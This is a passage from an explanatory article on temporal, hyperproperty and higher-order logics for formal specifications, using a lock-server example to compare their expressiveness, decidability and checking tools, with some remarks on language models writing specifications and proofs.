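# Higher-order, temporal and multi-run properties in specifications that AI systems write and check

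## Specifications, logics and checking tools

A formal specification uses a logic with exact rules to state what a computer system must do. Because the rules are exact, software can check a system against the specification. Engineers have written such specifications for decades, for processors, network protocols and other systems in which a rare error is expensive. Language models now do some of this work. They translate English requirements into logic, annotate programs and write proofs.

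A logic limited to simple facts about single runs of a system can't express many requirements, but a program can often decide its formulas without help. Richer logics can express requirements about secrets, about any number of users or about every possible scheduling policy, but somebody usually has to supply a proof. If machines can write these proofs with little effort, that could change the tradeoff, and which logic an AI system should write its specifications in depends partly on how much it does.

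Work with specifications involves writing, checking and judging, and any one can go wrong even if the others succeed. Writing means turning a requirement into a formula. In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, a study of language models as translators, Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) note that this is hard even for experts, because English is ambiguous and the meaning of temporal formulas is intricate. Checking means finding out whether a given system satisfies a given formula, which is a question with a mathematical answer. Judging means deciding whether the formula captures what people wanted. No checker can settle that alone, since it has only the formula to work from, so a system can pass a correct check against the wrong formula.

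### A lock server and its traces

In this example, a server owns a single lock. A client that needs sole use of a resource, such as a file, requests the lock. The server grants the lock when it is free, and the client later releases it. With two clients, four true-or-false propositions describe the situation at any moment. The proposition r₁ means that client 1 is waiting for the lock, h₁ means that client 1 holds it, and r₂ and h₂ mean the same for client 2.

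A state determines which propositions are true. A trace is the infinite sequence of states that one run of the system passes through. If a run stops, its trace repeats the last state forever, so finite runs need no separate treatment in the logic. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) uses this convention. In the following trace, both clients ask for the lock and get it in turn.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 and after |
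|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True propositions | none | r₁ | r₁, r₂ | h₁, r₂ | r₂ | h₂ | none |

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators about time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). A formula is true or false at each position of a trace, and the trace satisfies the formula if the formula is true at position 0. The definitions below follow Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2023).

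| Formula | True at position i when | On the trace above |
|---|---|---|
| X a ("next") | a is true at position i + 1 | X r₁ is true at 0 and false at 2 |
| F a ("eventually") | a is true at i or at some later position | F h₂ is true up to position 5 and false from 6 on |
| G a ("always") | a is true at i and at every later position | G ¬h₁ is false up to position 3 and true from 4 on |
| a U b ("until") | b is true at i or at some later position, and a is true at every position from i until then | r₁ U h₁ is true at 1, 2 and 3 and false elsewhere |

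The operators can be nested. G F a means that a is true infinitely often, and F G a means that a stays true from some point on. On the trace above, G F h₂ is false and F G ¬h₂ is true. A system satisfies an LTL formula when all of its traces satisfy it.

### Safety, liveness and fairness

The most basic requirement on the server is *mutual exclusion*: clients 1 and 2 never hold the lock together.

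G ¬(h₁ ∧ h₂)

This is a safety property, meaning that every violation shows up in a finite part of a run. Alpern and Schneider formally defined a set of traces as a safety property if every trace outside the set has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into the set. For example, if both clients hold the lock at position 7, nothing that happens at position 8 or later can make the trace satisfy the property.

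Clients also need *guaranteed service*: the server eventually grants every request.

G(r₁ → F h₁) ∧ G(r₂ → F h₂)

No finite part of a run can violate this requirement. Even if client 2 has waited a million steps, the grant can still come at the next one. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies it. In *Liveness*, Leslie Lamport, who created the specification language TLA+, responds to the complaint that "eventually" is too weak to be useful. He points out that adding a deadline, even one of a billion years, would make the requirement a safety property. He defends omitting the deadline as a compromise, because the requirement is then much easier to check than exact timing, and an algorithm that never terminates would miss any deadline anyway.

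Alpern and Schneider proved that every set of traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, the formula a U b splits into "a does not fail before b happens", which is a safety property, and "b eventually happens", which is a liveness property. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that every step preserves, while a liveness proof uses a quantity that cannot keep decreasing forever.

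Guaranteed service fails at once if client 1 takes the lock and crashes. A design note for a student lock server from the University of Washington admits exactly this: a client that fails while holding the lock deadlocks the system. The survey *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018) makes the general point that no interesting liveness property holds without an assumption of progress, roughly that a system able to take a step does not simply stop. A usable specification therefore puts its assumptions in front of its conclusion. For client 2 it might read

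G(h₁ → F ¬h₁) → G(r₂ → F h₂)

or in English, "if client 1 always lets go in the end, then client 2 always gets its turn".

Even this can fail, because the server may hand the lock back to client 1 every time. Fairness assumptions exclude such runs. Under weak fairness, the system eventually takes any step that stays possible from some point on. Under strong fairness, it eventually takes any step that is possible infinitely often, even if not continuously. With e for "the step is possible" and t for "the system takes it", weak fairness is F G e → G F t and strong fairness is G F e → G F t.

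Lamport's example of processes competing for a semaphore, which works much like the lock, shows the difference between weak and strong fairness. Under weak fairness, TLC, the model checker for TLA+, found a run in which process 0 waits forever while others enter and leave. Process 0 was able to enter infinitely often, but never continuously, so weak fairness did not require the system to let it in. With strong fairness for the entering step, every process that tried to enter eventually did.

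A specification can also pass a check without constraining anything, in which case the pass is vacuous. The documentation for P's *Lock Server* (P is a language for specifying distributed systems) lists two correctness properties: the server grants the lock to one client at a time (mutual exclusion), and it responds to a client only on request. A server that never responds satisfies both. Similarly, the formula for guaranteed service is true of any run in which no client makes a request. Detecting a vacuous pass takes separate tests, because the checker's verdict is the same either way.

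### Requirements that LTL cannot express

An LTL formula contains a fixed, finite list of propositions. For 100 clients, mutual exclusion needs one clause for each of 4,950 pairs, and for a server whose clients nobody can count in advance no finite list is long enough. First-order logic solves this with quantifiers over individuals, "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). The requirement that both properties hold for *any number of clients* becomes

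∀i ∀j. i ≠ j → G ¬(h(i) ∧ h(j))

∀i. G(r(i) → F h(i))

LTL cannot express some requirements, even ones that involve only a few propositions. Suppose the server must test for dead clients at every second step and may also test at the steps between. If p means "the server runs the test", then p must be true at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on, and can be true or false at the odd positions. Wolper (1983) proved in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* that no LTL formula expresses this. A natural attempt, p ∧ G(p → X ¬p) ∧ G(¬p → X p), forces p to alternate, so it wrongly rejects a server that runs the test at every step.

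Wolper's proof uses traces on which p is true everywhere except at a single position i. He showed by induction on the structure of formulas that one with n "next" operators has the same truth value on all such traces with i greater than n. The requirement, however, holds when i is odd and fails when i is even, however large i is. The remedy is to quantify over a proposition:

∃q. q ∧ G(q → X ¬q) ∧ G(¬q → X q) ∧ G(q → p)

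The new proposition q is true at even positions, and p must be true whenever q is. Since q assigns a truth value to each position in time, quantifying over q is a simple case of quantifying over functions.

LTL also cannot express an operator's requirement that a server reset always remain possible. The nearest formula, G F reset, requires that resets keep happening, which is much stronger. Lecture slides by Mike Gordon of Cambridge show that no other LTL formula works either, by comparing two systems. The first starts in state A, where it can stay or move to a reset state, and a reset is always possible. The second can only stay in A, so a reset is never possible. Every trace of the second system is also a trace of the first, so the second satisfies every LTL formula that the first satisfies. No LTL formula can therefore be true of the first system and false of the second, as this requirement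 is.

The requirement needs a logic in which time branches, such as computation tree logic (CTL). CTL expresses it as AG EF reset, meaning that from every state the system can reach (AG), some path leads to a reset (EF). Emerson and Halpern, in *“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited* (1986), consider linear time generally adequate for verifying an existing concurrent program, where what matters is what holds on all paths. They see a need for branching time when a specification must guarantee that certain alternatives exist.

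Neither logic can express *secrecy*. Suppose each request from client 1 carries private data, and what client 2 observes must not depend on that data. If two runs differ only in the private data, and client 2 gets the lock at position 5 in one and at position 9 in the other, the system leaks information. Each run is acceptable alone, so the leak shows only when the two are compared. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, named such requirements hyperproperties. A trace property is a set of allowed traces, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of allowed systems, each represented by its set of traces. A limit on the mean response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, though not a security requirement. Whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

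Standard temporal logics follow one path at a time. For this reason Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL, which adds quantifiers over traces to LTL. Write ℓ for the public input at the start (when each client will ask for the lock and how long it will keep it) and o for what client 2 receives from the server. Secrecy is then

∀π ∀π′. (ℓ(π) ↔ ℓ(π′)) → G(o(π) ↔ o(π′))

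where ℓ(π) is the value of ℓ on trace π, and ↔ means "has the same truth value as". Any two runs with the same public input must look the same to client 2 forever. This form, observational determinism, is strict. A server that picks among waiting clients at random fails it without leaking anything. A more permissive form, generalized noninterference, requires that for any two runs there exist a further run that combines the private data of one with everything client 2 can observe in the other. That "there exist" after "for all" will turn out to be expensive to check.

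Hyperproperties also complicate refinement, a common way of building systems. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, describes expressing correctness either as properties of a program's executions or as a second, more abstract program that the first one implements. In the second approach, the detailed program must refine the abstract one, meaning that the abstract program allows everything the detailed one does. Refinement only removes traces, so it never breaks a trace property, but it can break secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that freely chooses to output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A system that always outputs the secret bit is a refinement of this one, but it leaks the secret. Refinement preserves the strict formula above because the formula has only "for all" quantifiers, so removing traces cannot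 make it false.

The last requirement concerns *every fair policy*: the server must grant every request whatever fair scheduling policy it runs under. A simple policy is a function σ from step numbers to clients, where σ(n) is the client whose turn comes at step n. The policy is fair if every client keeps getting turns:

Fair(σ) means ∀i ∀n ∃m ≥ n. σ(m) = i

The requirement is then

∀σ. Fair(σ) → for every trace of the server under σ, ∀i. G(r(i) → F h(i))

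The variable σ ranges over functions, whereas i and j ranged over individual clients. A logic that quantifies over functions or predicates is higher-order. A server can violate the requirement even when turns are fair. Suppose turns alternate between clients 1 and 2, and the server offers the lock to the client whose turn it is, moving on if the lock is busy. If client 1 always holds the lock during client 2's turn and releases it just before its own turn, client 2 waits forever. A server that queues each request when its client's turn comes, and serves the queue in order, meets the requirement as long as clients release the lock.

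*Scenario Proofs for Verification of Distributed Protocols* (2026) uses the same kind of quantification to prove mutual exclusion for a lock without a central server. A function holder(t) specifies which node should hold the lock in period t. The current holder passes the lock on by sending the next holder a message stamped t + 1, and nodes ignore messages with old stamps. The proof does not assume a particular holder function, so it covers every possible order of handoffs.

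A property that quantifies over functions does not always need a higher-order tool. If a model of the server treats the turn as an input that can take any value at each step, its traces already include every policy of this simple kind. For a fixed number of clients, an LTL formula with a fairness assumption is then enough.

### Three kinds of checker

Software that checks specifications comes in three main kinds, which divide the labour between user and machine differently.

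| Kind | Takes in | Returns | The user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checker (TLC, NuSMV) | A model of the system, usually finite, and a temporal formula | "Yes", or a trace that violates the formula | The checker, and the match between model and real system |
| Auto-active verifier (Dafny, Verus) | A program with annotations | "Yes", or the annotation it could not establish | The verifier, its SMT solver (an automatic solver for formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data) and the compiler |
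| Proof assistant (Lean, Rocq, Isabelle) | Definitions, a theorem and a proof | Acceptance, or the step that fails | A small proof-checking program, and the definitions that link the theorem to the real system |

In all three cases the user must also trust the specification itself.

Model checkers are appealing because nobody has to explain why the property holds. Lamport's reader adds one line to the semaphore model, runs TLC and gets back the run in which process 0 starves. But the result covers only the model as given. A check with three clients does not by itself establish anything about four, so proving a property for any number of clients normally requires a further argument.

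Auto-active verifiers check code against contracts. A contract gives an operation a precondition, which must hold when a caller invokes it, and a postcondition, which must hold when it finishes. For the operation that grants the lock to client i, the precondition is that the lock is free, and the postcondition is that only client i holds it. The verifier turns each contract into formulas and passes them to the solver. Such contracts are safety properties because they rule out a bad event, namely an operation that starts with its precondition true and ends with its postcondition false.

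Users spend much of their effort on further annotations that help the solver. The tutorial for Ivy, a protocol-verification tool with a similar division of labour, works through almost exactly the lock example. Its connect action has the precondition that the server's semaphore is up, meaning that the lock is free. The user states mutual exclusion for all clients, and Ivy checks that it holds at the start and that every action preserves it. The check fails, and Ivy displays a state in which one client already holds the lock while the semaphore is still up, so a second client can connect. No real run reaches that state, but mutual exclusion alone does not rule it out. The user adds a second invariant, that no client is connected to a server whose semaphore is up, and the check succeeds. Together the two statements form an inductive invariant, one that is true in every starting state and that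 every step preserves, and the result holds for any number of clients. The user found the second invariant here, though Ivy can suggest candidates.

The user of a proof assistant supplies still more. The slides for UBC's lecture on *Verdi*, a framework for verified distributed systems in Rocq (then called Coq), list a specification, an implementation and a manual proof that connects them. In return, the user gets a higher-order logic that can state all five requirements on the lock server directly. LTL itself can be defined in this logic. Gordon treats a path as a function from numbers to states and each temporal formula as a function from paths to truth values. Defining one logic inside another is called embedding. When a proof assistant rejects a proof, however, the user learns only that this proof fails, and the theorem may still be true.

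A machine-checked proof guarantees a property of a running system only if the proof's assumptions hold. The lock server built with Verdi has a machine-checked proof of mutual exclusion. To run it, its developers translate the Rocq code into OCaml and link it to networking code that the proof assumes is correct. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems, including Verdi, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. The bugs came from violations of assumptions on which the verified parts relied.

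There are three views on how AI systems should use these tools. The first is that they should write specifications in decidable logics, because a tool can then reach a verdict without anyone writing a proof. The second is that they should use whatever expressive logic the requirement calls for, because AI can now write the proofs that used to make such logics too laborious. The third is that they should state the property in an expressive logic and then reduce it to simpler properties that automatic tools can check, such as an invariant or a safety property of two copies of the system running side by side.

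## Why richer logics are harder to check automatically

Software that works with specifications deals with four problems. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether anything could make a formula true. An unsatisfiable specification contradicts itself, so no system can meet it. Validity is the problem of deciding whether a formula is true in every possible case, which is equivalent to deciding whether its negation is unsatisfiable. Model checking means determining whether a particular system satisfies a formula, and synthesis means finding a system that does.

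A problem is decidable if some program solves it correctly, in finite time, for every input. Complexity theory sorts decidable problems into classes by how quickly the time or memory needed for the hardest inputs grows with input length. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates efficiently into it, which makes it one of the hardest in the class.

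### Propositions and time

A propositional formula has no temporal operators, so it describes a single state, and model checking only requires evaluating the formula in that state. Satisfiability is harder to decide because n propositions allow 2ⁿ states, any of which might make the formula true. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that the problem is NP-complete. NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check once found, and here a solution is a state that makes the formula true. Satisfiability is among the hardest problems in NP because propositions can represent the individual bits of a computation, and a formula can require each bit to follow from earlier ones.

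Sistla and Clarke proved in 1985 that LTL satisfiability and model checking are PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input, even if it takes exponentially long. To search for a trace that satisfies a formula, a program can record, for one position at a time, which parts of the formula are true there and which "eventually" clauses are still open. There are exponentially many possible records, but the program needs to keep only a modest number at once. Both problems are also at least as hard as any other in PSPACE, because an LTL formula can describe a very long computation that reuses a small memory, using X to relate the memory's contents at one step to its contents at the next.

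Demri and Schnoebelen (2002), in *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases*, studied which features of LTL make it hard to check. If F and G are the only temporal operators, satisfiability is NP-complete, as it is for propositional logic. Adding X makes it PSPACE-complete, even for formulas with only one proposition. The proof starts from formulas with n propositions, replaces each state of a trace with 2n + 2 positions, and encodes the n propositions in the values of a single proposition at alternate positions.

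A logic can express properties that another cannot and still be easier to check. CTL can express that a reset always remains possible, which LTL cannot, yet CTL takes less time to check. That time is linear in both the length of the formula and the size of the system, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic*. Adding quantification over propositions to LTL, as in the formula for a server that runs a test at every second step, makes checking harder. The extended logic is still decidable, but its complexity is non-elementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height, such as 2ⁿ or 2^(2ⁿ), bounds the time required.

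Synthesis is harder than model checking because a server must act before its clients do. Suppose a specification requires a warning light w to be on exactly when client 1 will be waiting at the next step, w ↔ X r₁. Many traces satisfy this formula, but no server can guarantee it, since client 1 can do the opposite of what the light indicates. Pnueli and Rosner proved that deciding whether a suitable system exists for an LTL formula is 2EXPTIME-complete, as Piterman (2022) explains in the lecture slides *Reactive Synthesis*. The time can grow as 2^(2ⁿ), where n is the length of the formula, and this number has 309 digits when n = 10.

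The classical method treats synthesis as a game between the system and its environment. It first translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, a finite-state machine in which each input leads to exactly one next state. This automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula. Sometimes the system cannot avoid needing a huge memory. For example, a fairly short formula can require a server to remember which of 2ⁿ possible messages it has received, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of received messages. According to *Graph Games and Reactive Synthesis*, the result discouraged researchers, and the field developed little for several decades.

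### Any number of clients

First-order logic, which has quantifiers over individuals but no temporal operators, is semi-decidable. Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929 guarantees a proof for every valid formula, so a program that lists all proofs eventually finds one. If the formula is not valid, the program may run forever. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide validity for every formula, because a first-order formula can express that a given computation halts.

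If a logic has both these quantifiers and temporal operators, even the guarantee that every valid formula has a proof is lost. "Eventually" means "after finitely many steps", and first-order logic alone cannot express "finitely many". With "eventually", a formula can describe the natural numbers exactly. Let c be a counter whose value changes over time, and let s be a fixed function that takes each individual to the next one.

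c = 0 ∧ G ∀x (c = x → X (c = s(x))) ∧ ∀x F (c = x)

The counter starts at 0, moves to the next individual at every step, and eventually reaches every individual, so each individual is finitely many steps from 0. If further clauses require that s never lead back to 0 and never take two individuals to the same individual, the individuals must form a copy of 0, 1, 2 and so on. A few more clauses define addition and multiplication. If N is the whole description, a statement A of arithmetic is true exactly when N → A is valid. A complete proof system, one that proves every valid formula, would therefore let a program list all the truths of arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

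Dana Scott proved in the 1960s that first-order temporal logic has no complete proof system, whether time is modeled as the natural numbers or the real numbers, according to *Strong completeness of a first-order temporal logic for real time* (2023). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that over the natural numbers, this holds even with only two variables and single-argument predicates. *Incompleteness of first-order temporal logic with until* (1988) proves incompleteness for essentially the logic that Manna and Pnueli introduced for verifying concurrent programs. TLA+ also combines first-order quantifiers with temporal operators, so no proof system for it can be complete either.

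Logicians have looked for fragments of first-order temporal logic that are easier to check automatically. In the monodic fragment, at most one free variable may occur inside a temporal operator. Guaranteed service for any number of clients, ∀i. G(r(i) → F h(i)), meets this condition because only i occurs there. The fragment has a complete proof system, and with further restrictions it is decidable. But expressing mutual exclusion requires stating that two clients are different, and once equality is added, the monodic fragment has no complete proof system, like the full logic.

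Incompleteness can affect short formulas. *The power of temporal proofs* gives a valid one that a typical proof system for temporal logic cannot prove, then proposes extra rules for defining auxiliary predicates. One of the simple systems it describes is as powerful as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, which are enough for most everyday reasoning about programs.

### Several runs at once

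For HyperLTL, model checking and satisfiability differ greatly in difficulty. The results below come from Finkbeiner's survey. NL means memory grows only with the logarithm of the size of the system, and EXPSPACE means it can grow exponentially.

| Trace quantifiers | Example | Satisfiability | Model checking, as the system grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only ∀, or only ∃ | Observational determinism | PSPACE | NL |
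| ∃ followed by ∀ | Some run serves client 2 at least as early as every other run does | EXPSPACE | PSPACE |
| ∀ followed by ∃ | Generalized noninterference | Highly undecidable | PSPACE |
| k switches between ∀ and ∃, with k ≥ 2 | | Highly undecidable in general | (k − 1)-fold exponential memory |

If a property uses only "for all" quantifiers, a checker can run several copies of the system side by side and look for a bad combination. Generalized noninterference also uses "there exists", because it requires that for any two runs a suitable third run exist. A checker can build an automaton that guesses the third run step by step and accepts the pair if any guess succeeds. But the property must hold for every pair, so the checker also needs an automaton that accepts the pairs with no suitable third run. That automaton must track all possible guesses at once, so n states can become 2ⁿ or more.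 Every further switch between "for all" and "there exists" repeats this step and adds another exponential to the automaton's size.

Model checking starts from a given finite system. Checking satisfiability means determining whether any set of traces satisfies the formula, and that set may have to be infinite. In *Deciding Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner and Hahn (2016) proved that satisfiability is undecidable once an "exists" quantifier follows a "for all". They also showed that a program can always decide whether one policy with only "for all" quantifiers implies another. The program checks whether the first policy can hold while the second fails. This produces a formula in which "exists" quantifiers come before "for all" quantifiers, and satisfiability is decidable for such formulas.

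The exact difficulty of the general HyperLTL satisfiability problem remained open until *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable, HyperCTL\* Is Even Harder* (Fortin, Kuijer and colleagues, 2023) settled it. A semi-decidable problem amounts to determining whether some finite object exists, such as a proof. HyperLTL satisfiability is as hard as determining whether an infinite object exists, namely a function on the natural numbers that meets a given arithmetical condition. This level of difficulty is called Σ¹₁. No program can list all the satisfiable formulas or all the unsatisfiable ones.

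The hardness proof uses the problem of deciding whether finitely many types of square tile with coloured edges can cover an infinite quarter-plane so that touching edges match and a chosen tile appears infinitely often in the bottom row. In a HyperLTL formula, a trace can represent one row of tiles. The formula requires that every row have another row that fits on top of it (∀π ∃π′), and that the chosen tile appear infinitely often in the bottom row (G F). Liveness contributes to the difficulty. Finkbeiner reports that unsatisfiability is at least semi-decidable if the part of the formula after its trace quantifiers is a safety property. For liveness properties in general, satisfiability stays at the Σ¹₁ level.

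Requirements about several runs are also hard to check when the number of participants is unlimited. Waldburger, Weil-Kennedy and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Hyperproperties for Population Protocols*, studied systems in which arbitrarily many identical agents meet in pairs and change state. For these systems, checking LTL formulas about the agents' actions is decidable, but checking HyperLTL formulas is undecidable, even if each temporal part of the formula mentions only one run. Synthesis from HyperLTL is also undecidable, even with only two "for all" quantifiers, because they can express that each component's output depends only on what that component observes. Designing a lock without a central server is a task of this kind, since each node sees only part of what happens.

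Macedo and Pacheco (2025), in *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models*, report that alternating quantifiers remain particularly challenging for automatic verification, and that many approaches require the user to supply the runs that an "exists" quantifier calls for. Their own tool does not require this, but it checks only models of a limited size. In one example, a system for managing conference papers has three reviewers and three articles. If the editor picks arbitrarily among an article's reviews, nothing leaks and generalized noninterference holds, but the strict form of secrecy fails. If the editor also consults reviews of other articles, information leaks and both properties fail. Only generalized noninterference, which uses alternating quantifiers, distinguishes the two designs.

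### Functions and predicates

Higher-order logic can describe the natural numbers without any temporal operator. The induction axiom does most of the work:

∀P. (P(0) ∧ ∀n. (P(n) → P(n + 1))) → ∀n. P(n)

The axiom covers every predicate P, including "is finitely many steps from 0". That predicate is true of 0 and passes from each number to the next, so it must be true of everything, and no individuals exist beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. The argument about the truths of arithmetic therefore applies here as it did to first-order temporal logic, and higher-order logic has no complete proof system. The meaning of "every predicate" is also partly unsettled, because it depends on which subsets exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) points out that the usual axioms of set theory do not determine how many subsets an infinite set has.

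All this assumes the standard semantics, in which ∀P ranges over all predicates. Henkin showed in 1950 that a different definition of validity restores completeness. In Henkin's general models, ∀P ranges over a chosen collection of predicates, which may leave some out. Under this stricter definition, a formula is valid only if it is true in all general models, and the usual axioms and rules can prove every valid formula.

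When general models are allowed, axioms no longer characterise the natural numbers. Some general models contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary natural number. In such a model, "client 2 gets the lock at step m" may be true only for an m that no real run would reach. Anything proved still holds in the standard models, because they are among the general ones. But a formula that is true in every standard model may have no proof, because it fails in a nonstandard one.

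Even when a proof in higher-order logic exists, finding it automatically poses another problem. To apply a general theorem to a particular goal, a prover must find values for the theorem's variables that make the two match, a step called unification. If the variables stand for individuals, a fast algorithm finds the most general solution or reports that none exists. If they stand for functions, one equation can have several unrelated solutions. For example, F(a) = g(a, a) holds if F(x) is g(x, x), g(a, x), g(x, a) or g(a, a). Huet showed in 1973 that unification is undecidable for third-order variables, and Goldfarb showed in 1981 that it is undecidable even for second-order variables, according to *Simply typed lambda calculus*. The difficulty arises with induction because a prover applying the axiom above must choose P, and the obvious choice is often too weak to complete the proof.

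### What worst-case results imply

A lower bound concerns the hardest inputs, not how common they are or whether anybody would write them. Solvers for propositional logic handle many industrial formulas with millions of propositions, but standard methods fail on some small ones, such as the formula for placing 50 pigeons in 49 holes with no two sharing a hole.

LTL model checkers work well in practice, and Demri and Schnoebelen wanted to know why. The theory only partly supports the common explanation that real formulas rarely nest temporal operators more than two deep, or three with fairness. Satisfiability is NP-complete without nesting, but already PSPACE-hard with two levels. The formulas that people write must be manageable for other reasons as well. One is that they are usually short, and model-checking time grows exponentially only with the size of the formula and linearly with the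 size of the system.

Undecidability likewise concerns all inputs taken together. No program, including a language model, can decide the validity of every first-order formula, but infinitely many formulas are still easy to decide. The difficulty depends on the formula rather than the language it is written in. A propositional formula stated in Lean is still propositional, and Lean can pass it to a propositional solver. Incompleteness has not stopped large projects either. Popescu's *Completing Gordon's Higher-Order Logic* lists the verified operating system kernel seL4 and a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres among the successes of proof assistants.

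Worst-case results do limit what a tool can guarantee. Given enough time and memory, a checker for a decidable logic can answer every input, but no checker for an undecidable logic can guarantee this, so some questions may go unanswered. Even a guaranteed answer may be of little use if it takes too much time or memory. Waldburger and colleagues note that model checking is Ackermann-complete for LTL formulas about the actions of agents that meet in pairs, which means that the time and memory required can outgrow every fixed tower of exponentials.

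### Obstacles in practice

Model checkers usually run out of memory because the system has too many states, not because the formula is too complex. Each client of the lock server is idle, waiting or holding the lock, so 20 clients have 3²⁰ joint states, about 3.5 billion. Storing them at eight bytes each takes about 28 gigabytes, and five more clients multiply that by 243. This growth is called state explosion. In a correct server, at most one client holds the lock, which leaves only about 11.5 million states. But if the server also records the order in which clients are waiting, the number rises above 10¹⁸. Checking secrecy on two copies of a system squares the number of states. Model checkers can use less memory by representing many states with one formula or by treating interchangeable clients as identical, but how much this saves depends on the system.

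Auto-active verifiers such as Dafny and Verus have a different problem. An SMT solver can decide many formulas about particular numbers and arrays. A quantified fact, however, stands for any number of particular facts, and the solver has to choose which of them to use. Solvers commonly rely on triggers, which are patterns that cause the solver to create an instance of the fact whenever a matching term appears. Suppose that every client has a numbered ticket, and that the solver starts with this fact:

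∀i. ticket(next(i)) = ticket(i) + 1

The goal is to prove that some client's ticket is one higher than client a's. If the trigger is ticket(i), it matches the term ticket(a) in the goal, so the solver creates the instance with i = a, which shows that next(a) is the required client. But the new instance contains the term ticket(next(a)), which also matches the trigger and produces ticket(next(next(a))), and the process repeats. If the goal were false, the solver could continue until it ran out of time. The narrower trigger ticket(next(i)) prevents this loop, but it matches nothing in the goal, so the solver misses an easy proof. A failed attempt therefore does not show that the goal is false. An unrelated edit can also break a working proof by removing a term that used to match the trigger.

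A safety proof for any number of clients needs an inductive invariant. For a finite system, the set of reachable states can serve as the invariant, and a model checker finds it by exploring. For an unbounded system, somebody has to invent an invariant strong enough to imply the requirement. Checking a proposed invariant requires reasoning about only one step at a time, but finding one means solving for an unknown predicate. No algorithm can do this for all programs, since such an algorithm could also decide which programs halt. In the Ivy example, the missing invariant was easy to find because the tool displayed the state to exclude. In larger protocols, an invariant may have to refer to things the program never stores, such as the history of all messages.

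Proving a liveness property takes more than an invariant. No finite run can refute such a property, so a model checker for a finite system looks for a loop. If a run returns to an earlier state without serving client 2, it can repeat the same steps forever. An unbounded system might never serve client 2 and still never return to an earlier state. For example, if new requests always went ahead of client 2's, the line in front of it could grow forever.

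The decreasing quantity in a liveness proof is called a rank. For the server that queues each client's request when a fair policy σ selects that client, the rank while client 2 waits to be selected is the number of steps until σ next selects it, which is finite because σ is fair. Once client 2's request is in the queue, the rank is the number of clients ahead of it, which decreases each time one of them releases the lock.

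The proof has to rank every position in the queue below every stage of waiting for a turn. A single number chosen at the start does not work as the rank, because nobody can predict how long the queue will be when client 2 joins it. Between releases the rank stays the same, and only the assumption that every holder eventually lets go guarantees that it will decrease again. The person or program writing the proof must therefore find the rank, the order in which to compare its values, and the fairness assumption that applies at each stage.

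### Finding a proof and checking one

In a formal proof, every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The higher-order logic that Popescu describes, which underlies Isabelle/HOL and several other proof assistants, has four axioms and eight rules at its core. One rule derives ψ from ϕ → ψ and ϕ, and a program can check such a step by comparing symbols. Logicians define a proof system so that a program can always decide whether a given text is a proof. This is possible even when the logic is undecidable or incomplete, because the checker examines only the proof it receives.

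Finding a proof is generally harder than checking one. Checking a 100-step proof takes 100 steps, but if each step uses one of eight rules, there are 8¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of rules, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, without counting the formulas to which each rule could apply. There is also no general way to tell when to stop searching. In first-order logic, no computable function of a formula's length limits the length of its shortest proof. If one did, a program could try every proof up to that length and so decide validity, which no program can do. Some short theorems therefore have only enormous proofs, which are impractical even to check.

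Users of proof assistants rarely write out every step of a proof, and instead call programs that fill in the details. Checking the result can be slow, because some steps require long calculations. But the outcome does not depend on where the proof came from, so the search can use unreliable methods. If a language model produces a hundred wrong proofs and one right one, a correct checker accepts only the right one. Whether models find proofs often enough for this to matter is an empirical question. A failed search establishes little, since the formula may be false, true but unprovable in the system, or provable by a proof the search did not reach.

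## The case for logics that a machine can decide

A checker for a decidable logic can determine whether a requirement holds, whereas a failed proof search leaves the question open. When the requirement doesn't hold, the checker can usually supply a counterexample, a concrete case in which it fails. People who favour such logics for AI-written specifications value counterexamples more than extra expressive power. A language model's wrong formulas look much like its right ones, so the model needs outside correction, and a counterexample shows what to correct. If a check takes seconds and needs no human involvement, the model can revise its work many times.

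The developers of Ivy made this argument for human users, years before language models wrote specifications. In *Paxos Made EPR*, Padon, Losa and colleagues (2017) wanted a tool that takes a protocol and a proposed invariant and always produces, in finite time, either a proof that the invariant is inductive or a counterexample. A counterexample here is a single step from a state that satisfies the invariant to one that does not. They had three goals: people who are not experts in the tool should be able to read the invariants, the solver should prove every inductive invariant, and every counterexample should involve a finite number of computers so that a user can inspect it.

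Earlier projects had fallen short of the second goal. The developers of IronFleet, which verified distributed systems in Dafny, found the undecidability of their SMT solver's task a major hurdle. Padon and colleagues also compared their method with a proof in Isabelle. The invariants were very similar, but the restricted logic offered automation that users could predict. Isabelle passes proof steps to automatic provers that work in undecidable theories, and when these provers fail, as they often do, an experienced user has to complete the proof.

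### A decidable fragment of first-order logic

Ivy is based on a fragment called effectively propositional logic (EPR). In basic EPR, a formula may contain relations and constants but no functions, and when all its quantifiers are written at the front, every "there exists" must come before every "for all".

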